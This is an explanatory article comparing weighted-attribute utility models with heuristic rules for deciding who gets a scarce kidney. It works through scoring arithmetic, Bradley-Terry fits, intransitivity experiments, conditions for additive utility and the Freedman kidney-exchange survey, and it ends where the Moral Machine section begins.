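# Weighted-attribute utility models and heuristic procedures in moral allocation decisions

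## What is the difference between weighing attributes and following a rule?

Weighted-attribute utility models and heuristic procedures are two ways of describing how people decide who gets a scarce life-saving good, such as a donor kidney, a ventilator in a full intensive-care unit or a place in a rescue boat. In a weighted-attribute model, each candidate has attributes, such as age or time on a waiting list, and each attribute is weighted by its importance. The model multiplies each attribute's value by its weight, adds the products to get a score, which economists call "utility", and favours the candidate with the higher score. A heuristic is a decision procedure that deliberately ignores part of the information. Computer scientists who model moral choices have mostly used scores, while a long line of research in psychology suggests that people use heuristics.

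Many of the examples involve kidneys, because the shortage is severe and somebody has to choose who gets one. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty members of the public, who were told in a briefing that roughly 100,000 people in the United States need a transplant. Most of those waiting depend on dialysis, which does the work of a healthy kidney but takes hours at a time, several times a week. Researchers usually study the choice through pairwise comparisons, in which participants read descriptions of two candidates and pick the one who should get the kidney. For *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) drew up eight fictional patients and asked 289 people to imagine that they had a single kidney to allocate. Each person went through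 all 28 possible pairs.

Suppose one kidney is available for two patients. Patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, has one dependent and has waited 7 years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited 2 years. They are otherwise alike. The choice is hard, and reasonable people disagree about it. Keswani and colleagues used a similar pair, with a few more details about each patient, from an earlier study in which many people changed their answer when shown the same pair again. Their own interviewees split 12 to 8 in favour of the patient with the dependent.

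### Adding up a score

A weighted-attribute model gives each attribute a weight, a number for its importance. Suppose someone gives 0.1 points for each life-year gained, 0.6 for each dependent and 0.1 for each year waited. These weights are made up to show the arithmetic.

| Attribute | Weight | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained | 0.1 per year | 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 | 20 × 0.1 = 2.0 |
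| Dependents | 0.6 each | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 0 × 0.6 = 0 |
| Years waited | 0.1 per year | 7 × 0.1 = 0.7 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Score | | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Patient A scores slightly higher than B. A loses a full point to B on life-years but gains 0.6 for the dependent and 0.5 for the wait. This is compensation, meaning that strength on one attribute can make up for weakness on another. The weights determine how much of one attribute makes up for a given amount of another. Here one dependent counts as much as six life-years, and a year of waiting counts as much as one. A large enough change in one attribute can therefore always reverse the decision. If B stood to gain 21 years instead of 20, the scores would be equal, and at 22 years B would win.

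Taken literally, the model implies that a person with these weights picks A every time, however thin the margin. Real people are not so regular, least of all in close cases. Modellers therefore add a logistic choice rule, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

Here exp is the exponential function. When the scores are equal, the formula gives 0.5. As A's lead grows, the probability rises towards 1, more and more slowly. In our pair A leads by 0.1, which gives a probability of about 0.525, only slightly better than an even chance.

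That probability can describe either a group or one person. Freedman and colleagues pooled all their respondents' answers, so in their work it is the chance that a randomly selected respondent prefers A. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, fitted a separate model to each person, so in their work it is how strongly that person leans towards A. A probability of 0.525 might therefore describe a nearly evenly split population whose members are each quite sure of their answers, or one person who is unsure.

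The overall size of the weights determines how reliably choices follow the score, while their ratios determine the trade-offs between attributes. Multiplying all three weights by ten still makes a dependent worth six life-years, but it increases A's lead from 0.1 to 1 and raises the probability of choosing A to about 0.73.

The formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Their model treats each comparison as a contest between two players, A and B, with strengths p(A) and p(B). The probability that A beats B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If each player's strength is the exponential of their score, the two formulas are the same.

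In practice, the researcher estimates the weights and strengths by finding the numbers that best fit people's choices. Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary patients, X, Y and Z, and 100 people judging each pair. 63 choose X over Y, 72 choose X over Z and 58 choose Y over Z. Only relative strengths matter, so one can fix X's at 1. The best fit then puts Y at 0.57 and Z at 0.40, which yields predictions of about 64, 71 and 59 per cent. Each prediction is off by about a point because two adjustable numbers have to fit three percentages, so changing one number to improve one prediction makes another worse. When the model includes attributes, the procedure is the same except that the researcher estimates a weight for each attribute and calculates the strengths from those weights.

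### Leaving things out

In *Heuristic decision making*, Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011) describe heuristics as efficient cognitive processes, "conscious or unconscious", that leave out some of the information. So "deliberately", in the definition above, means only that the omission is part of the procedure; the person following it may not notice. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier also contest the older assumption that saving effort must reduce accuracy, and argue that how well a shortcut works has to be determined case by case.

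A lexicographic rule ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. The decision-maker compares them on the most important attribute and looks at the next one only if the first is tied. Someone who puts life-years first compares 20 with 10 and gives the kidney to B, without considering the dependent or the seven years of waiting. Cousins and colleagues call this the prominent-feature heuristic. The choice depends on which attribute comes first, so a person who starts with dependents or time waited gives the kidney to A.

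In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) made a well-known case for such procedures, which they called one-reason decision making. They used computer simulations to compare their algorithm Take The Best, which neither looks up nor combines all the available information, with procedures that do. But they were studying inferences about the world, which can be checked against facts, and it is much harder to make that kind of comparison for kidney allocation.

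Tallying, by contrast, treats every attribute as equally important. The decision-maker counts how many attributes favour each candidate and chooses the one with more. Life-years favour B, while the dependent and the wait favour A, so A wins by two to one. Tallying is crudely compensatory, since a win on one attribute cancels a loss on another, but it ignores the size of each win.

Threshold rules treat an attribute, or a difference between candidates, as relevant only beyond a cut-off. A person might ignore waiting time until it reaches five years, in which case waiting time gives A a claim and B none. The cut-off may also apply to the gap between the patients. Under a strict lexicographic rule, a single extra month of life would settle the matter, and a natural repair is to treat life-years as tied whenever they are close. If "close" means within 5 years, the 10-year gap between our patients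 counts and B gets the kidney. If it means within 12, the patients are tied on life-years, the decision passes to dependents and A gets it, so two people who state the same rule could disagree about this pair.

Weighting, tallying and at least one version of the threshold rule all select A, so it helps to change the patients and see what each procedure then selects.

If B gains 40 years instead of 20, B's score rises to 4.2, and the probability that someone with the weights above chooses A falls from 0.525 to about 0.13. A person who tallies still picks A by two to one, and would do so even if B gained 100 years. If B gains only 20 years but A has five dependents, A's score rises to 4.7 against B's 2.2, and someone using the weights is very likely to choose A. A person who puts life-years first still gives the kidney to B.

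In a weighted-attribute model, any attribute with a nonzero weight can overturn the decision if its value is large enough, whereas a heuristic prevents some attributes from overturning it at any value. People may see this as a defect or a merit of heuristics. Someone who thinks that no number of dependents should outweigh a patient's own prospects of survival will like a lexicographic rule that ranks survival first for this reason.

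The distinction between the two is not sharp, however. To test their methods, Cousins and colleagues simulated a decision-maker who gives one point to the patient with more life-years to gain, one point to each patient who has any dependents, and one point to each who has been waiting for more than six years. The decision-maker then adds random noise to the difference between the patients' scores. In our example, A gets two points and B gets one, and with the noise level they used, A would get the kidney about 84 per cent of the time. This procedure adds up points, as a weighted model does, but ignores the number of dependents and most of the information about the wait.

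Part of the rule would fit what statisticians call an additive model, in which each attribute contributes separately to the score, but not necessarily linearly. Waiting time, for example, may add nothing for six years and a fixed amount from then on. The weighted-attribute model is the special case in which every extra year, or every extra dependent, adds the same amount as the one before.

### Predicting a choice, describing it and judging it

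Three questions about any such model are easy to confuse: whether it predicts the choice, whether it describes how the person made the choice, and whether the choice is right.

A volunteer on a hospital committee who gives the kidney to A may have traded the attributes off against each other, roughly in line with the weights. She may instead have counted each patient's advantages, or decided as soon as she read the word "dependent". All three accounts predict her choice correctly, but at most one describes how she made it. The others lack process fidelity, which is how closely a model matches the steps a person takes to reach a decision.

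A new comparison can help distinguish weighing from following a rule. If the volunteer still chooses A when B's gain doubles to 40 years, that choice is evidence against the weights above. But weights that give dependents far more importance would also predict it, so a record of choices may be consistent with several procedures.

Knowing a person's procedure also may not be enough to predict her choice. Someone can truthfully report that she looks at life-years first and turns to dependents only when life-years are close. We still can't tell which of our two patients she will choose until we know what she means by "close."

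A model that correctly predicted every answer in a survey would reproduce the respondents' prejudices and misunderstandings along with their considered judgements, so accurate prediction doesn't establish whether A *should* get the kidney. Freedman and colleagues did not recommend their weights for real use, because their respondents came from an online work platform, might not represent the public and had no expert advice on, for example, the outlook for a patient whose skin cancer is in remission.

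They also warn against reading too much into the numbers. In their results, the patient with the highest strength, 1, was 30 years old, rarely drank and had no other serious illness. The runner-up, who differed only in having had skin cancer, had a strength of about 0.24. This ratio of more than four to one means that people very reliably preferred the healthier patient, but a record of their choices can't establish that saving the healthier patient is four times as important.

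Which of the three questions matters most depends on what the model is for. A psychologist trying to explain moral judgement needs to know the process behind it, and a correct forecast is only evidence about that process.

Other researchers want to set policy. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors, and an algorithm matches them. Often several sets of matches produce the same number of transplants but for different people. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) explains that the algorithm then needs a utility function to choose among them. The American exchange has relied on ad hoc weights chosen by a committee. Freedman and colleagues proposed estimating the weights from people's survey answers and using them only to break such ties, so that they never reduce the number of transplants.

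Another aim is to guide machines that must act without asking anyone. Freedman and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving car with a split second to decide whom to hit, and online advertising, where each choice is too trivial for human attention but the choices together may not be. It is debatable how closely such machines need to follow human reasoning. Cousins and colleagues think accurate prediction may be enough for an online recommender system, but in healthcare and criminal sentencing they want the model to follow the person's reasoning too. They point out that kidney allocation has no "ground truth" to check an answer against, so the people whose judgement the model is supposed to represent must be able to inspect how it reached its answer.

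## When can a set of weights represent someone's judgements?

Suppose a researcher could ask someone about every possible pair of patients and get a firm answer each time. A set of weights represents those answers if the person always picks the patient with the higher score and is indifferent whenever the scores are equal. Whether such weights exist depends only on the pattern of the answers, so weights may perfectly reproduce the judgements of someone who follows a strict rule and may fail to reproduce those of someone who feels that she is weighing things up.

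Weights like the 0.1 per life-year and 0.6 per dependent used earlier can represent a person's judgements only if four conditions hold, each stricter than the last. First, the person's preferences must be complete and transitive. Second, there must be a utility function that gives each patient a single number and ranks patients in the person's order. Third, that number must be a sum of separate contributions from the attributes (additivity). Fourth, each contribution must change by the same amount with every extra unit of its attribute (linearity).

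### Ranking patients without going in circles

Preferences are complete if, for any two patients, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a person who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. The ordering of numbers is complete and transitive, so no score can represent preferences that lack either property. Researchers often impose completeness by not letting participants answer "neither", so the interesting violations in survey data are of transitivity.

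The two conditions are also sufficient when the list of patients is finite, as Bouyssou and Pirlot explain in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to the measurement of preferences. One way to build the score is to give each patient a point for every patient on the list, including themselves, whom the person ranks no higher than them. If the person prefers A to B, transitivity ensures that every patient who earns B a point also earns A a point. A also gets a point for A, but B does not, because the person ranks A above B. A therefore scores higher.

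Such a score contains only the ranking, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 could just as well be 300, 2 and 1. The gaps between scores start to matter when a model also predicts how often someone chooses each option, as the logistic choice rule does. Suppose someone chooses A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time. The odds are 1.5 and about 2.33. Under the logistic rule these multiply, which predicts that she will choose A over C about 78 per cent of the time. If she does so only 65 per cent of the time, her majority choices are still transitive, but no fixed scores will fit all three percentages under this rule.

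Some reasonable rules fail at the first step. For example, a person comparing three new patients might decide by waiting time whenever the gap in life-years between two of them is smaller than 5.

| Patient | Life-years gained | Years waited |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 16 | 3 |
| C | 12 | 6 |

Patients A and B are 4 life-years apart, so the person treats them as tied and gives the kidney to B, who has waited longer. B and C are also 4 apart, so the person chooses C, who has waited longer than B. But A and C are 8 apart, which is too large a difference to ignore, so the person chooses A, who has more life-years to gain. A utility function would have to give B a higher number than A, C a higher number than B, and A a higher number than C, which is impossible because A's number would have to be higher than itself. Adding attributes or replacing the weights with a neural network doesn't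 help as long as the model gives each patient one score and favours the higher.

The rule also gives no answer when all three patients want the same kidney. If the person compares A with B first and then compares the winner with C, C gets the kidney. Starting with B and C gives it to A, and starting with A and C gives it to B.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. His example was an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. When two candidates' IQ scores differ by less than 3 points, the employer therefore hires the more experienced one. Forecasts of life-years after a transplant are also uncertain, so the same reasoning applies to allocating kidneys.

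Circular rankings arise because the cut-off applies to the gap between two patients. A person who instead sorts patients into fixed bands, say 10 to 14, 15 to 19 and 20 to 24 life-years, will never rank them in a circle. She will rank A above B and B above C. But she will treat 15 and 19 years as equal and 19 and 20 as different, which is hard to defend if she ignores small gaps because forecasts are imprecise.

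Tallying can go in circles as well. Here are three patients with marks from 0 to 5 on each attribute:

| Patient | Medical benefit | Dependents | Waiting time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| E | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| F | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

E beats D on two of the three attributes, F beats E on two, and D beats F on two. But F has the highest total and D the lowest.

A person can use all the information that these rules discard and still make choices that form a cycle. Suppose she squares each gap in marks, because she thinks a gap twice as large matters more than twice as much. D leads E by 3 on medical benefit and trails by 2 on each of the other two attributes, so D wins by 9 to 8. E beats F by 9 to 8 in the same way. F trails D by 1 on two attributes but leads by 4 on waiting time, so F wins by 16 to 2. These choices again form a cycle, in the opposite direction from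 the one the tally produces.

Someone might compare two patients one attribute at a time, adjust each gap and add up the results. Tversky proved that, with three or more attributes, this method is sure to avoid cycles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) only if each adjustment multiplies the gap by a constant. The choices are then the same as if the person had scored each patient separately. Tversky also thought people would often find it easier to compare attribute by attribute, because comparing two people's intelligence is simpler than judging the combined effect of one person's intelligence and emotional stability.

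### How often do people really cycle?

Tversky tried to produce cycles in the laboratory. His first experiment used five gambles whose chances of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He showed the chances as black sectors on a disc, without numbers, so that neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay out. He expected people to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were neighbours and the better chance when they were far apart. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern, and had each judge every pair 20 times over five weeks. The majority choices of six of the eight formed cycles, five of which Tversky counted as statistically significant.

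Tversky's second experiment is closer to choosing between patients. Thirty-six undergraduates chose between college applicants, each described by percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again kept only the students who seemed to follow the rule, this time 15, and gave them new applicants whose ability scores he had spaced to suit each student's apparent cut-off. Of the sets of three applicants, 30.7 per cent produced a cycle, compared with the 19.9 per cent he would have expected from students with transitive preferences who sometimes answered inconsistently. None of the students had noticed their cycles. When shown his, one student said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", and then agreed that the rule behind them was a reasonable way to choose.

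To test whether reliable cycles were possible, Tversky selected people and options likely to produce them, so neither experiment measures how common they are. In the second, he also told the students that ability mattered most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which came close to suggesting the rule.

A deeper objection concerns his rule that a person prefers one option to another if she chooses it more than half the time. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober point out that someone whose ranking changes from one occasion to the next can appear to have cyclical preferences even if each ranking is transitive. Suppose a volunteer ranks three patients A, B, C when she thinks mainly of survival; B, C, A when she thinks of their families; and C, A, B when she thinks of the queue. If each ranking is equally common, she will choose A over B two-thirds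 of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A.

This explanation can still be tested. Under it, if she chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time and B over C 90 per cent of the time, she must choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time, because she can depart from the order A, B, C on at most 20 per cent of occasions. Regenwetter and colleagues applied limits of this kind to Tversky's eight gamblers. Six fell outside the limits, but only one by more than chance could explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, adding two new sets of gambles, and only one student broke the limits significantly. Their test caught about 77 per cent of a wide range of simulated violations, so they are unlikely to have missed a common pattern.

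Other studies mostly support Regenwetter and colleagues. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, looked for the same kind of cycle, and Birnbaum (2010) found it in very few people across four later studies. However, Regenwetter and colleagues report that a 2005 Bayesian reanalysis favoured Tversky's conclusions, though they object that it did not consider changing rankings as an explanation. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, have since developed a simpler version of Tversky's gap-by-gap model to account for the disputed results.

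Nearly all of this evidence concerns small gambles. Regenwetter and colleagues did not retest the experiment on college applicants, which is the one most like kidney allocation, because three answers per pair were too few for their method. The volunteer with three moods would still be a problem for anyone fitting weights. She is consistent at every moment, but a logistic rule with one fixed score per patient can't produce her percentages, since it would need A to score above B, B above C and C above A. Representing her judgements requires several sets of weights and a model of when she uses each.

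### Lexicographic rules and the limits of a single number

A strict lexicographic rule never produces circular preferences, and weights can sometimes reproduce it exactly. Suppose the attributes are three yes/no questions, in order of importance: would the patient gain at least 10 years, does the patient have any dependents, and has the patient waited at least 5 years? Weights of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce the rule because each weight is larger than the sum of the weights after it.

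| At least 10 years gained (4) | Any dependents (2) | At least 5 years waited (1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 6 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 5 |
| Yes | No | No | 4 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| No | Yes | No | 2 |
| No | No | Yes | 1 |
| No | No | No | 0 |

The scores rank the eight kinds of patient in lexicographic order because each weight is larger than all the later ones together, so a patient who loses on the first question can't catch up on the other two. A fourth question at the top of the list would need a weight of 8. Tallying is even easier to represent with weights when the attributes are yes/no questions, since it gives them all a weight of 1. It produces cycles only when the person counts how many attributes each patient is ahead on, and those attributes have three or more levels.

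A researcher who finds weights of 4, 2 and 1 therefore can't tell whether the person added anything up. Someone who stops at the first difference and someone who adds up all three products will give the same answer to every question the researcher could ask about these patients.

If someone uses one attribute only to break ties on another, the ratio of the two weights has to grow without limit as the attributes are measured more finely. Suppose life expectancy comes first and waiting time second, and records give both in whole months, with waits of up to 10 years. One extra month of life must outweigh 120 months of waiting, so a month of life needs more than 120 times the weight of a month's wait. If the records are in days, a day of life needs more than 3,650 times the weight of a day's wait.

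In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no utility function can represent the lexicographic order when both attributes are continuous, meaning that they can take any value within a range. This is true whether the function adds up the attributes or combines them in some other way.

To see why, suppose such a function existed. For every possible life expectancy, consider two patients who share it, one who has not waited and one who has waited a year. The second must have a higher utility, so there is a gap between their two numbers. In a pair with a slightly longer life expectancy, both patients rank above both patients in the first pair, so the new gap lies entirely above the old one. Each life expectancy therefore has its own gap on the number line, and no two gaps overlap.

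Every gap on the number line contains a fraction, so each life expectancy would have its own fraction. But one can arrange all the fractions in a numbered list, and Georg Cantor proved that one can't do this with all the values in a continuous range. There are therefore more life expectancies than fractions, so the function can't exist.

The person in this argument has complete and transitive preferences, so those two conditions do not guarantee a utility function when attributes are continuous. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, complained that finance textbooks got this wrong. Hospital records contain only finitely many different values, so for kidney allocation the result matters mainly as a warning about how to interpret very large weights. When a fitted model gives one attribute hundreds of times the weight of another, the person may not be trading them off at all.

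### When the attributes can be added up separately

If a score is additive, anything two patients have in common cancels out when their scores are compared. If both are 30, age adds the same amount to each score, so the choice between them should be the same as if both were 70. Decision analysts call this condition preferential independence (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975, *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*).

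The rule "dependents count only if the patient is young" violates it.

| Age of both patients | First patient | Second patient | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 life-years, no dependents | 18 life-years, two dependents | Second |
| 70 | 20 life-years, no dependents | 18 life-years, two dependents | First |

The rows differ only in an attribute that the two patients share, yet the choice changes. This is an interaction, so an additive model that gives dependents enough weight to get the first row right will get the second row wrong. A utility function can still represent the rule if it scores combinations of age and dependents instead of scoring each separately.

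Studies have found such interactions. Birnbaum ran this kind of test in his studies of gambles. He changed something that both options shared and checked whether people's choices reversed, and most people showed interactions between the probability of winning and the prizes. In kidney allocation, Cousins and colleagues fitted a model to one participant for whom life-years mattered only if the patient had no dependents.

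Some apparent interactions disappear if one changes the scale. The QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, multiplies years of life by a number for their quality, so that 10 years at a quality of 0.8 count as 8. An extra year is worth more at high quality than at low, so years and quality appear to interact. Taking logarithms removes this interaction, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and it keeps the patients in the same order. Bouyssou and Pirlot use the same step to show that a multiplicative model can be rewritten as an additive one. The step doesn't work if the model also adds points for dependents to the QALYs, because the number of dependents needed to make up for poor quality then varies with the number of years.

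With only two attributes, independence says merely that more life-years are better whatever the number of dependents, and more dependents are better whatever the number of life-years. A person can satisfy both requirements, and have a utility function, without being additive. Suppose this is how someone ranks nine patients, with 9 as the best:

| Life-years gained | No dependents | One dependent | Two dependents |
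|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 15 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 20 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The numbers rise along every row and down every column. She prefers 10 years with one dependent (3) to 15 years with none (2), so the first dependent is worth more to her than the step from 10 years to 15. She prefers 15 years with two dependents (8) to 20 years with one (7), so the second dependent is worth more than the step from 15 to 20. If the attributes added up, the two dependents would together be worth more than the two steps, and she would prefer 10 years with two dependents to 20 years with none. But she prefers 20 years with none (6) to 10 years with two (4). Perhaps she will give up five years for the sake of a dependent but thinks ten is too many.

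Her judgements violate a condition called double cancellation. When one adds the first two comparisons, the value of 15 life-years and the value of one dependent appear on both sides and cancel, which gives the condition its name. It is central to additive conjoint measurement, a theory that Debreu developed in economics in 1960 and that the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey developed independently in 1964. They showed that, for two attributes, double cancellation and a few technical conditions guarantee an additive score. One of these technical conditions rules out attributes that are infinitely more important than others, as in a lexicographic order. With three or more attributes, preferential independence for every group of attributes can replace double cancellation.

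These results also explain how to measure the value of a life-year. Bouyssou and Pirlot compare it with measuring length by laying copies of a standard rod end to end and counting them. Two patients' claims can't be laid end to end, but one attribute can serve as the measuring rod for another. Suppose a person is indifferent between a patient who gains 10 years and has waited 2 years, and one who gains 12 years and has not waited. Suppose she is also indifferent between 12 years with a 2-year wait and 15 years with none. The steps from 10 to 12 life-years and from 12 to 15 are then worth the same to her, because each makes up for the same wait.

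### Straight lines, units and ranges

The person's answers in that example fit an additive model but not a linear one. Two extra life-years on top of 10 are worth as much to her as three on top of 12, whereas a linear model would use a single weight per life-year and value every year the same. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method for estimating weights, assumes linearity unless the researcher transforms the attributes first, which is why Tversky describes it as a special case of the additive model.

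Someone who considers only whether a patient has dependents, not how many, also makes judgements that are additive but not linear. A fixed weight per dependent will either underrate the first dependent or overrate the rest. But if the researcher records dependents as yes or no, one weight represents this person's judgements exactly. The same applies to a cut-off on waiting time, provided the researcher knows where the cut-off is. Whether weights can represent a judgement therefore depends partly on how the researcher records the patients' attributes.

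The size of a weight also depends on the unit used to measure its attribute. In the earlier kidney example, the weights were 0.6 for a dependent and 0.1 for a life-year. If we count life in decades, the weight for survival becomes 1.0, which is larger than the weight for a dependent. If we count it in months, the weight falls to about 0.008. The choices are the same in every case, so the original weights don't show that dependents matter six times as much as survival.

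Even with the units fixed, which attribute matters more depends on how much the patients differ. Suppose the candidates for a kidney stand to gain between 5 and 25 years and have between zero and two dependents. Survival can then change the score by up to 2 points and dependents by up to 1.2. In another hospital, where every candidate stands to gain between 10 and 14 years, survival can change the score by only 0.4, and dependents will decide far more cases. Committees with the same values could truthfully describe survival as their main criterion in the first hospital and a minor one in the second.

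For the same reason, using people's 0-to-100 ratings of the importance of survival as weights is risky. One person may be thinking of the difference between a few months and 30 years, and another of the difference between 12 years and 13. "How many extra years of life would make up for one dependent?" is harder to answer, but the answer has units (years per dependent), and it determines the ratio of the two weights if the person's judgements are linear.

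## How well do fitted weights predict people's choices?

Survey answers rarely meet all four conditions, since people make slips, change their minds and disagree with one another. Researchers still fit weights to the answers and measure how often the model predicts which candidate people picked. For moral choices, this work began with answers from the kidney survey by Freedman and colleagues and from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare.

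### Eight patients and one kidney

Before asking anyone to choose between patients, Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to name four attributes that a kidney policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not. Participants wrote their own answers, although the instructions mentioned age as an example. They named age 80 times as something that should count and 10 times as something that should not. The counts were 53 and 5 for habits such as diet and drug use, and 44 and 9 for illnesses that patients can't control. Dependents, the attribute that decides our earlier example in favour of patient A, came next with 18 and 5. The researchers left dependents out of the main survey because participants named them so much less often than the top three.

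These counts measure what people thought of, which may differ from what they would accept. Nine answers proposed criminal record, but Freedman and colleagues suggest that perhaps 30 people would have accepted it if asked directly.

They then gave each of the three remaining attributes two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before the diagnosis, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. The 289 people who judged all 28 pairs of the eight resulting patients produced 8,092 answers. These people took an average of seven minutes, or at most 15 seconds per choice.

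| Age | Drinking | Other illness | Share of comparisons won | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 94.0% | 1 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | None | about 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Skin cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | None | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Skin cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

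The scores look more extreme than the shares because the model converts scores into shares with the formula p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). The top patient's score is over 300 times the bottom patient's, so the model predicts that people will choose the top patient over the bottom one about 997 times in 1,000.

The scores give each patient a chance of being chosen over each of the seven others, and the average of these chances almost exactly equals the patient's share. This match is not evidence that the model is right, because the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores always make each patient's expected number of wins equal the actual number. The shares would match even if the model were badly wrong about particular pairs.

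In 19 of the 28 pairs, one patient is at least as good as the other on all three attributes, assuming that people prefer younger, healthier patients who drink less. These easy pairs need no trade-off. The fitted scores imply that always guessing the higher-scoring patient would be right about 85 per cent of the time. That figure combines roughly 90 per cent on the 19 easy pairs with 73 per cent on the nine that pit one attribute against another. Any model with the right direction of preference on each attribute will predict the easy pairs equally well, whatever weights it uses.

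Freedman and colleagues wanted weights for an algorithm, and they tested the weights by simulating what the algorithm would do. They did not hold out any answers to check whether the scores predicted them.

### Do the disadvantages add up?

The researchers estimated a separate score for each patient, without assuming how age, drinking and illness combine. Readers can therefore use the scores in the table to check whether an additive model would have been enough.

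In the logistic choice rule, the Bradley-Terry score is the exponential of the utility. If each disadvantage subtracts a fixed amount from the utility, it multiplies the score by a fixed factor. Skin cancer alone reduces the score from 1 to 0.236, and heavy drinking alone reduces it to 0.103. An additive model therefore predicts a score of 0.236 × 0.103, or about 0.024, for a young patient with both, whereas the fitted score is 0.036.

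| Disadvantages | Additive prediction | Fitted score | Fitted ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy drinking and cancer | 0.0244 | 0.0357 | 1.46 |
| Age 70 and cancer | 0.0166 | 0.0241 | 1.45 |
| Age 70 and heavy drinking | 0.0072 | 0.0113 | 1.57 |
| All three | 0.0017 | 0.0028 | 1.62 |

The additive model ranks all eight patients correctly, but patients with more than one disadvantage do better than it predicts. For example, when a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer competes with a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank, the additive model gives the younger patient a 26 per cent chance of being chosen, while the fitted scores give 34 per cent.

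A disadvantage lowers a patient's score less when the patient already has one other disadvantage, but not when the patient already has two. Cancer multiplies the score of a young, light-drinking patient by 0.24. The factor is about 0.35, a milder penalty, for a patient who is either old or a heavy drinker, and 0.24 again for a patient who is both. Age and drinking follow the same pattern. People may penalize a second disadvantage less because they have already marked the patient down, but that can't be the whole explanation, since a third would then matter even less.

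Disagreement between respondents could produce this pattern even if every one of them had additive preferences. Someone who cares mostly about age and someone who cares mostly about drinking still agree that the patient with no disadvantages should come first and the patient with all three should come last. They disagree only about the patients in the middle, so pooling their answers puts those patients close together and the top and bottom ones far away. Respondents may also make fewer mistakes when one patient is better in every respect. The pooled scores can't show which explanation is right because they don't record which answers came from the same person.

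### Breaking ties in a simulated exchange

Freedman and colleagues tested the effect of the weights in 20 simulations of five years of daily matching in a kidney exchange. The standard algorithm found matches for about 62 per cent of patients of every type. The weighted algorithm broke ties by choosing the set of matches whose patients had the highest total score. It matched the same proportion overall, but patients with the highest-scoring profile got a match nearly twice as often as those with the lowest-scoring profile.

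Nearly all of this difference was among patients whose blood type made them hard to match, such as those with type O, who can accept only type O kidneys. The choice of tie-breaker changed little for other patients.

The size of the weights made almost no difference. Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, and the algorithm matched almost the same proportion of each type of patient. The two sets of scores can still lead to different choices. Suppose an exchange can help either the top and bottom patients in the table or the second and third. The first pair has the higher total under the original scores (1.003 to 0.339), but the second pair does under the evenly spaced ones (1.997 to 1.993). Such disagreements evidently came up too rarely to matter, or cancelled out.

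The result partly answers a criticism by Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They thought the main weakness of the kidney work was that it treated how often people choose a patient as a measure of how much good the transplant does. If only the order of patients matters, this mistake matters little. The failure of additivity also matters little, since the additive predictions put the patients in the same order. But the order is enough only because Freedman and colleagues never let the weights reduce the number of transplants. An algorithm that could give up two low-scoring patients to save one high-scoring patient would depend heavily on the exact numbers.

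Some later studies using the same kind of survey don't fit numerical weights. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares people with language models on 28 pairs drawn from eight patients, and uses rankings because exact utility functions could be hard to infer. People tended to prioritize age over drinking, while many of the models did the reverse. DeepSeek's models chose by age regardless of the other attributes, much as a lexicographic rule would.

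### Forty million decisions about a runaway car

With only eight patients, everyone can judge every pair. The Moral Machine can present millions of different dilemmas, so most get few or no answers, and a model has to estimate how people would judge them. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

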